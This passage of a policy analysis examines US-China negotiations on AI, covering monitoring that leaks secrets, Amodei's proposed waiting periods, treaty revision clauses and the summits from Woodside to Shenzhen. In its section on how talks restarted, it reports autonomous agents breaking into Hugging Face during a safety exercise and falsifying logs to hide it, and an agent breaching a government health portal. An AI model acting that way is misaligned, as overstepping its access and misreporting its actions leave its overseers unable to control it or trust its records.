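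### When better monitoring makes a deal harder

Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses. In *Proving the Negative* (2026), Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Canada's Western University, is more concerned about the secrets that monitoring reveals. He considers a modest agreement in which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance and let monitors confirm them, without capping what the models could do. He starts from Coe and Vaynman's argument that inspections can expose weaknesses, and adds that monitors will use AI too.

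Better analysis would help inspectors find a hidden training run, but it would also let them learn more from seemingly harmless data. A series of bare totals could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and patterns of outages could show how reliable a country's computing base is. A rival could also store the data and analyse it years later with a better system. A government that feared this would hand over less, leaving more doubt about whether it was complying. Opponents of the agreement would use that doubt to demand more access.

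Daley gives an example of such opposition from the nuclear test-ban debate. A country could muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a large cavern. This was physically possible, but its effectiveness depended on uncertain assumptions about geology, construction and the other traces a test would leave. Opponents of a ban chose the assumptions most favourable to cheating and argued that any remaining possibility of cheating was unacceptable. Opponents of an AI agreement could argue this way at least as easily, since nobody knows exactly how large a hidden training run would need to be.

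Daley's cycle is a conjecture, because no such monitoring of AI exists yet. The factory sensor the Americans devised for the INF Treaty also shows that engineers can sometimes check one fact without exposing others. But in Gan's example, a fairly small loss of secrets would prevent a deal. If the loss cost each country three-quarters as much as the monitoring itself, the pause could not begin.

Daley wants monitoring systems that let the inspected country check what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. He also wants governments to test such systems together before their positions harden. The best precedent is the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing methods that later went into the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Two decades is too long for AI, so Daley proposes short test cycles that the participants can revise. Agencies, companies and independent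 scientists would measure what a system detects, what it leaks and how quickly it gives warning. They could begin with separate national or unofficial exercises.

Detection speed matters because a system that finds a forbidden training run after someone has trained and copied the model "provides information, not a warning". In Gan's example, the response window shrinks by about a month and a half every six months, so yearly tests would fall about three months behind between rounds.

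### Amodei's waiting period

Amodei proposes a waiting period that would be short but would recur with every major model. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) calls a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and instead outlines American legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies, and limits on the pace of development. A company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a model with significantly greater capabilities to improve future ones. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

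Anthropic is trying a 14-day version by itself. It has also postponed pretraining its next model from November to January and used the time to fix more than 18,000 security issues, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

The waits would gain less time than they seem to. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the proposal in the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. A 60-day wait for each new AI model delayed superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days, because researchers keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei (2026) had argued in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk. Even if the delay grew in proportion to the wait, gaining one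 year would require a wait of nearly six months for each AI model.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is nearly speechless at how inadequate the 14-day offer is, and thinks Anthropic should stop regardless of what its competitors do. The AI Futures Project also wants much more. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably require a deal with Beijing.

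Gan's simulations give another reason to include China. They test a similar rule that requires the leader's researchers to use a model that is a fixed number of months old. Without a rival, the rule lowers the chance of a catastrophe caused by the leader from 75 to 68 percent. With a follower racing, it raises the overall chance of a catastrophe from 80 to 87 percent, because it slows the leader most when the models are most dangerous and lets the follower catch up. ChinaTalk is less worried, because Chinese developers who learn from American models would have less to learn from if the Americans slowed down. But the risk still rises in Gan's simulations, which already include that effect.

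### Which revision clauses suit AI?

Different parts of an agreement would need different clauses. Inspections could tighten automatically, a technical body could update the measurements, and checkpoints could determine when the limits loosen. Based on Gan's numbers, the two governments should also review the whole agreement within about 18 months, rather than the five years Finke recommends.

**Automatic adjustment** works best where the change is predictable. A rule that inspectors must detect cheating within ten months would be adequate at the start of Gan's pause but too slow a year later, when the follower needs only 8.61 months to catch up. The treaty could shorten the deadline on a fixed schedule, with no further negotiation. A compute cap that tightened automatically would be much riskier, because estimates of how fast algorithms are improving differ widely. Developers know the most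 about their own efficiency gains, and a developer that hid them would keep its cap too loose. A government behind in algorithms could exaggerate everyone's gains to get a tighter cap.

**A standing technical body** could choose new tests and correct the formulas as evidence came in. The Cold War commissions did useful work like this, but they could not act unless both governments agreed. An AI body would be faster if its technical changes took effect unless both governments objected. Either government could still appoint experts with instructions to stall. The companies would also have influence, since the body would depend on their data. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi doubts that any specification for a risk report could stop a determined company from gaming it, and complains that Anthropic already keeps one safety framework for California's law and another for its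 own use.

Short terms force governments to review an agreement before conditions have changed too much. But SALT I took about 30 months to negotiate, so an 18-month AI agreement would need almost continuous talks. Expiry would also be dangerous, because after two years of Gan's pause both countries have 16 times as much computing power as at the start and could use all of it on the day the limits lapsed. The side that expected to gain most from this could let the talks fail. A safer rule would keep the old limits in force for a few months if renewal was late, though the side they favoured might then drag out the talks.

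**Checkpoints** depend on evidence rather than a date. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* describes Amodei's version, in which a model that reached a set level of capability would need proof of specific safety properties before its developer could go further. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports a similar proposal from OpenAI for successive limits. This approach suits AI because the limits stay in place if safety research is slow. But a country that was behind could reject the evidence to hold the leader at the checkpoint while it caught up. A developer could also divide a large advance into several models, none of them "significantly" better than the last.

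Amodei's waiting period has a similar loophole. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic exempts safety, security and alignment work from its 14-day wait and decides for itself what counts as such work. Much of that work also makes models more useful. If each government could classify its own laboratories' research, both could keep improving their models during the wait while reporting compliance.

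## What have the United States and China negotiated on AI so far?

By early December 2026, the United States and China had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, to set up a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents, and to leave the decision to use nuclear weapons to humans. American officials said the two presidents had also agreed to keep humans involved in other major military operations. None of the announced agreements limited chips, training compute or what models can do. The nearest Cold War precedent for the warning channel is the 1963 hotline, but Washington and Moscow had settled what the hotline was and where each end would be, which the United States and China had not yet done for their channel.

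### Woodside, Geneva and Lima

President Joe Biden and Xi met in Woodside, California, in November 2023 and agreed that their governments should talk about AI. The White House said the talks were meant to reduce the risks of advanced AI systems. Beijing simply listed an AI dialogue among several new areas of cooperation.

The first meeting took place in Geneva in May 2024 and went badly from Washington's point of view. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls it a mismatch. The United States sent technical experts, led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while China sent political and foreign policy officials. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, Chinese ministries for science and industry also took part, but only in a supporting role. Beijing seemed to see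 the dialogue as a way to steady the whole relationship, as it had with climate talks, while Washington wanted a specialised channel for managing particular dangers.

The United States also contributed to the mismatch. American officials had said beforehand that they would not negotiate over export controls, the topic Beijing most wanted to discuss. The Chinese delegation protested the controls anyway. The two governments issued separate accounts of the talks, announced no limits, and held no second round before Biden left office.

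When they met in Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed on the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to a White House statement quoted in Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. The official Chinese summary echoed it. This was the first time the two countries had made any progress on nuclear weapons and AI together, but it was not clear whether further talks would follow.

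The Lima statement covers only the final decision to use nuclear weapons. An AI system could still judge whether a radar had detected an attack and recommend a response, and a president with a few minutes to decide might do little more than approve it. Neither government offered to show the other how its command system worked. The promise also required little change from either government, since neither was known to want a machine to make the final decision.

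### How the talks restarted

Official interest revived in 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments with its ability to break into computer systems. Trump visited Beijing in May. *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (South China Morning Post, 2026) reports that China afterwards confirmed the two countries would hold a formal dialogue on governing AI, and that both feared misuse by terrorists and criminal gangs.

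At the same summit, the two presidents agreed to build what the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) calls a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". In the Cold War literature, "strategic stability" concerns incentives to strike first. Here it has little to do with those incentives and describes the whole relationship, including trade and Taiwan.

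Security incidents involving AI agents soon gave the United States and China another reason to talk. Nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide what they had done, according to a Reuters report cited in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

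On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, and they agreed on a formal dialogue and an "incident line". According to *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months*, Bessent said the next day that he wanted protocols on the leading dangers, such as uncontrollable agents and non-state actors. Nothing on Bessent's list would require either government to restrain its own programme. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also targeted dangers from third parties, but each superpower made concessions to get it.

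China Media Group's *中美成果共识丰富双边关系内涵* (2026), a state radio report, counts the New York talks as the first AI dialogue and places them under the existing trade consultations. Senior officials could therefore discuss AI through a channel they already used, but tariff disputes could also disrupt the talks. The two presidents extended their trade truce by only two months that week.

### What each side wrote down

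Xi's state visit to Washington ended on 25 September without a joint statement. The White House released its own list of results that night, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and Xinhua published Beijing's eight points the next day in *中美达成八点成果共识* (2026). The table compares the two governments' wording in September and after the November summit in Shenzhen.

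| Matter | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | "Super intelligence", which both leaders agreed to use | "Artificial intelligence", with no mention of a new name |
| Dialogue, September | Established, to discuss "risks and benefits"; next exchange by November | Agreed to establish, for the same purpose; next round in November |
| Incident channel, September | Agreed to establish | Agreed to establish |
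| Human control, November | Humans involved in major military operations | AI always under human control; nothing specific about the military |
| Limits, November | "Joint guardrails" | Communication and coordination to prevent safety risks |

The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the fact sheet that contains the American wording on the dialogue. Trump prefers "super intelligence" as a term for AI in general because he thinks "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. The dialogue's American name therefore does not show that the two governments had agreed to discuss superintelligence as researchers use the term.

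HK01's *中美成果清單比較* finds much overlap and no obvious contradiction between the two countries' September lists of outcomes. The agreement on AI was real but limited. The lists differed more on military matters. Beijing's included a promise, absent from Washington's, that the two armed forces would soon sign a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention. Washington's list, as reported in HK01's *習近平訪美 白宮公布特朗普成果清單*, recorded that Trump had pressed for arms control talks among the United States, China and Russia, which Beijing's did not mention.

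### What would count as an incident?

Some people compared the AI channel to the Cold War "red telephone", but Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had said which incidents would be serious enough to justify using it. Little had changed by 17 November, when EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

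Experts interviewed by VOA suggested different triggers for an alert. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought one might follow when an autonomous agent gained unauthorised access to internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected alerts to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital.

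Triolo's trigger would cover the Hugging Face break-in, but Chan's might not, unless the damage was serious. Neither would clearly cover the Australian breach, because the victim was in a third country. A very low threshold would hide important warnings among minor ones. Anthropic's monitors alone have blocked about 21,000 agent decisions, most of which would matter little to the Chinese government.

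Triolo also said that each government would first need to require major AI companies to report serious incidents to it. In 1967, when Johnson used the hotline set up in 1963 to tell Kosygin about American aircraft, he already knew where they were going. A president today might learn about a runaway agent from the company that built it or from a victim.

Even a prompt warning might not settle who was responsible. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguished accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks using AI, but the two could look the same to the affected country. A message disowning the agent would help if the receiving government believed it, but a government behind a deliberate attack could send the same message. To be believed, the sender might have to explain how the agent got in, and so reveal what its models could do. Triolo thought that whether the channel lasted would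 depend on how the two sides protected sensitive information.

### The November meeting in Shenzhen

Bessent gave the fullest American account of the dialogue's purpose in a speech in New York on 10 November. He said it should guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings between the two systems. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. This was the closest the talks had come to addressing model capabilities, though the plan was to compare ways of measuring those capabilities rather than to limit them.

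Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. According to the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (2026), Xi called for more communication and coordination to prevent AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. The two presidents also agreed to draw up an action plan for US-China relations as a whole.

Trump went further in public, telling NBC that he and Xi agreed it would be good to have at least some minimal limits on AI, but when the interviewer asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not discussed definitions (張, 2026, *特朗普：APEC之行意義重大*). The next day he announced "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) describes this as a new position for him and notes that he gave no details of what the guardrails would be, when the two sides would negotiate them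 or how they would apply.

Bessent described a more specific understanding on 20 November. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". These are very different rules. If a general approves an offensive and AI systems then choose hundreds of targets, the general has satisfied the second rule but not the first.

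Either version is broader than the Lima statement but has weaker backing. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. United Daily News' *川習三會* lists officials at the meeting who came mostly from foreign policy, trade and finance, and it names neither country's defence minister. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that the governments would still have to decide which actions are "major" and how much a human has to do.

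Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's army wants AI to help it decide faster than its enemies. He warned that commanders under wartime pressure might come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless the rules made clear which decisions people must make. A rule that only requires a human to be present would not prevent this reliance.

It is unclear whether the dialogue's November round took place. Bessent and He Lifeng both attended the Shenzhen meeting, which Bessent had said would advance the dialogue. But the Chinese account mentions no separate session on AI, and Bessent and Trump did not describe one in their reported remarks on 20 November. The meeting between the presidents may have replaced the round, or officials may have met without announcing it.

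### Why neither side wants to slow down

Trump's main objection to a slowdown is that the United States is winning. After the September summit he told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He put the American lead at a year or a year and a half and did not want to "open it up" to China. In November he said that "whoever wins SI wins", as quoted in Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). Bessent adds that the lead is the best protection against Chinese models, which he says are already being used in cyberattacks.

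Trump's claim of a 12-month lead weakens his own objection. In the AI Futures Project's model, Amodei's 60-day waits would delay superintelligence by about four months. If China kept its own pace, a 12-month lead would shrink to eight months, and the lead of six or seven months that ChinaTalk estimates would shrink to two or three. A government that believed Trump's figure could therefore slow down a little and keep most of its lead, but it would have more reason to hesitate if it believed ChinaTalk's.

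Bessent has also suggested that the decision belongs to the companies, saying after the Hugging Face break-in that they "can slow down anytime they want to". Each company may be able to slow down, but none of them can make its Chinese competitors do the same.

China's position is harder to establish. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that Trump wrote before the September summit that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was "China's position also". A few days later he said China wanted "to stop our progress". Xi's public remarks support neither claim. He spoke of developing AI for good and keeping it under human control, but he neither asked for a slowdown nor ruled one out. Diao Daming, a scholar at Renmin University, said on state radio that the two countries should manage the "pace and direction" of AI, but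 he was not speaking for the government.

Chinese distrust of American motives is much better documented. Asia Times (2026) reports that state media and commentators thought Washington had sought the talks because it feared losing its lead, and expected it to tighten controls on China's AI industry anyway. The Commerce Department did so in November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, when it restricted remote access to advanced chips, which Chinese companies had been renting in datacentres abroad. China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

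Cui Fan, a Chinese trade scholar, told Global Times that Washington seemed to want the two countries to manage risks jointly while it kept its technological advantage. Bessent would probably agree with that description. But Beijing could see a limit on AI, combined with American chip controls, as a way to keep China in second place permanently.

### Would China use limits to catch up?

Trump's complaint that China wants to stop American progress is a version of the older argument that authoritarian rivals use arms control to hold back the United States while they catch up. The well-timed Soviet freeze proposals that Christopher Ford recalled are a reasonable precedent. China also has a motive to use negotiations this way. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said at a panel covered by VOA that the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch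 up.

Beijing's behaviour so far does not fit well with the argument that it hopes to slow its rival through negotiation, since a government with that aim would presumably propose limits. Tsinghua CISS, a Chinese university centre for security studies, complains that Beijing has set out no clear public agenda for the dialogue, which leaves the United States to shape much of it. American officials who fear a Chinese trap have therefore had to guess at its terms. Secret proposals are possible, and Beijing's approach could change if it decided that limits would help China.

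Which country gained from a limit would depend on its terms. Suppose American models score 100 on some agreed scale and Chinese models 90, and each country gains 10 points every six months. If both stopped today, the United States would keep its 10-point lead. If both could advance to a ceiling of 110, American companies would reach it in six months and Chinese companies in a year, and the lead would disappear. A cap on chips set above what China can obtain would restrict only the United States. Each government's suspicion is therefore justified for some limits but not others.

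The dialogue could also help China even if the two sides agree on no limits, which is a more immediate concern. An exchange of testing methods might teach Chinese developers what American laboratories have learned about their own models. Brookings lists China's access to American models, open-source models and chip export controls among the questions the two sides still need to address, and all of these are hard to keep out of a technical discussion.

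### A hotline or a SALT?

The incident channel is like the hotline, since it is meant to prevent misunderstandings and doesn't limit what either country can build. Bessent's rule on military AI looks more like the Incidents at Sea agreement because it concerns conduct. But under that agreement, the navies had written rules and met every year to discuss complaints. The promised memorandum on military crisis communication might come closer to that model once the two sides sign it.

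The AI talks do not yet resemble SALT. When SALT began in 1969, both governments were willing to discuss limits on weapons that satellites could count, and the Soviet Union had almost caught up in launchers. The United States and China have not agreed on what to count, and Trump believes he has a large lead. Some of the same obstacles affect nuclear negotiations. In Shenzhen, Trump, Xi and Putin agreed only to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. Trump said it was very hard to ask a country with 4,000 warheads to give up half, while Global Times called three-way negotiations unfair because China's arsenal is much smaller.

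Talks on AI limits would become more likely if Washington stopped expecting to stay ahead, or decided that its lead was worth less than it had thought. Bessent thinks Chinese chipmakers are "probably many years behind", so Washington may not change its view soon. A disaster could also change minds in Washington and Beijing, as the Cuban missile crisis did before the United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline. McGuire said the modest results of the September summit might already be close to the most the relationship can support for now.

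Beijing would probably want a concession on export controls in return, and Washington has less to offer than it might seem. Chinese companies have ordered few H200s, the most advanced Nvidia chip they can buy under licence, according to Bessent. Better chips would be a more valuable offer, as would the remote access that the Commerce Department has just restricted. But Trump said on 20 November that he wanted to sell China only "older chips" and would accept selling none, though he conceded that China would then make its own.

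Trump's position on AI limits has changed faster than his position on chips. In September he wanted to leave AI as it was, but two months later, after a series of technology outages at home, he was promising joint guardrails. He and Xi plan to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami. At that meeting, they could name the offices that will run the incident channel without either country giving up any capability. To negotiate limits, at least one country would have to say what it wanted to limit.
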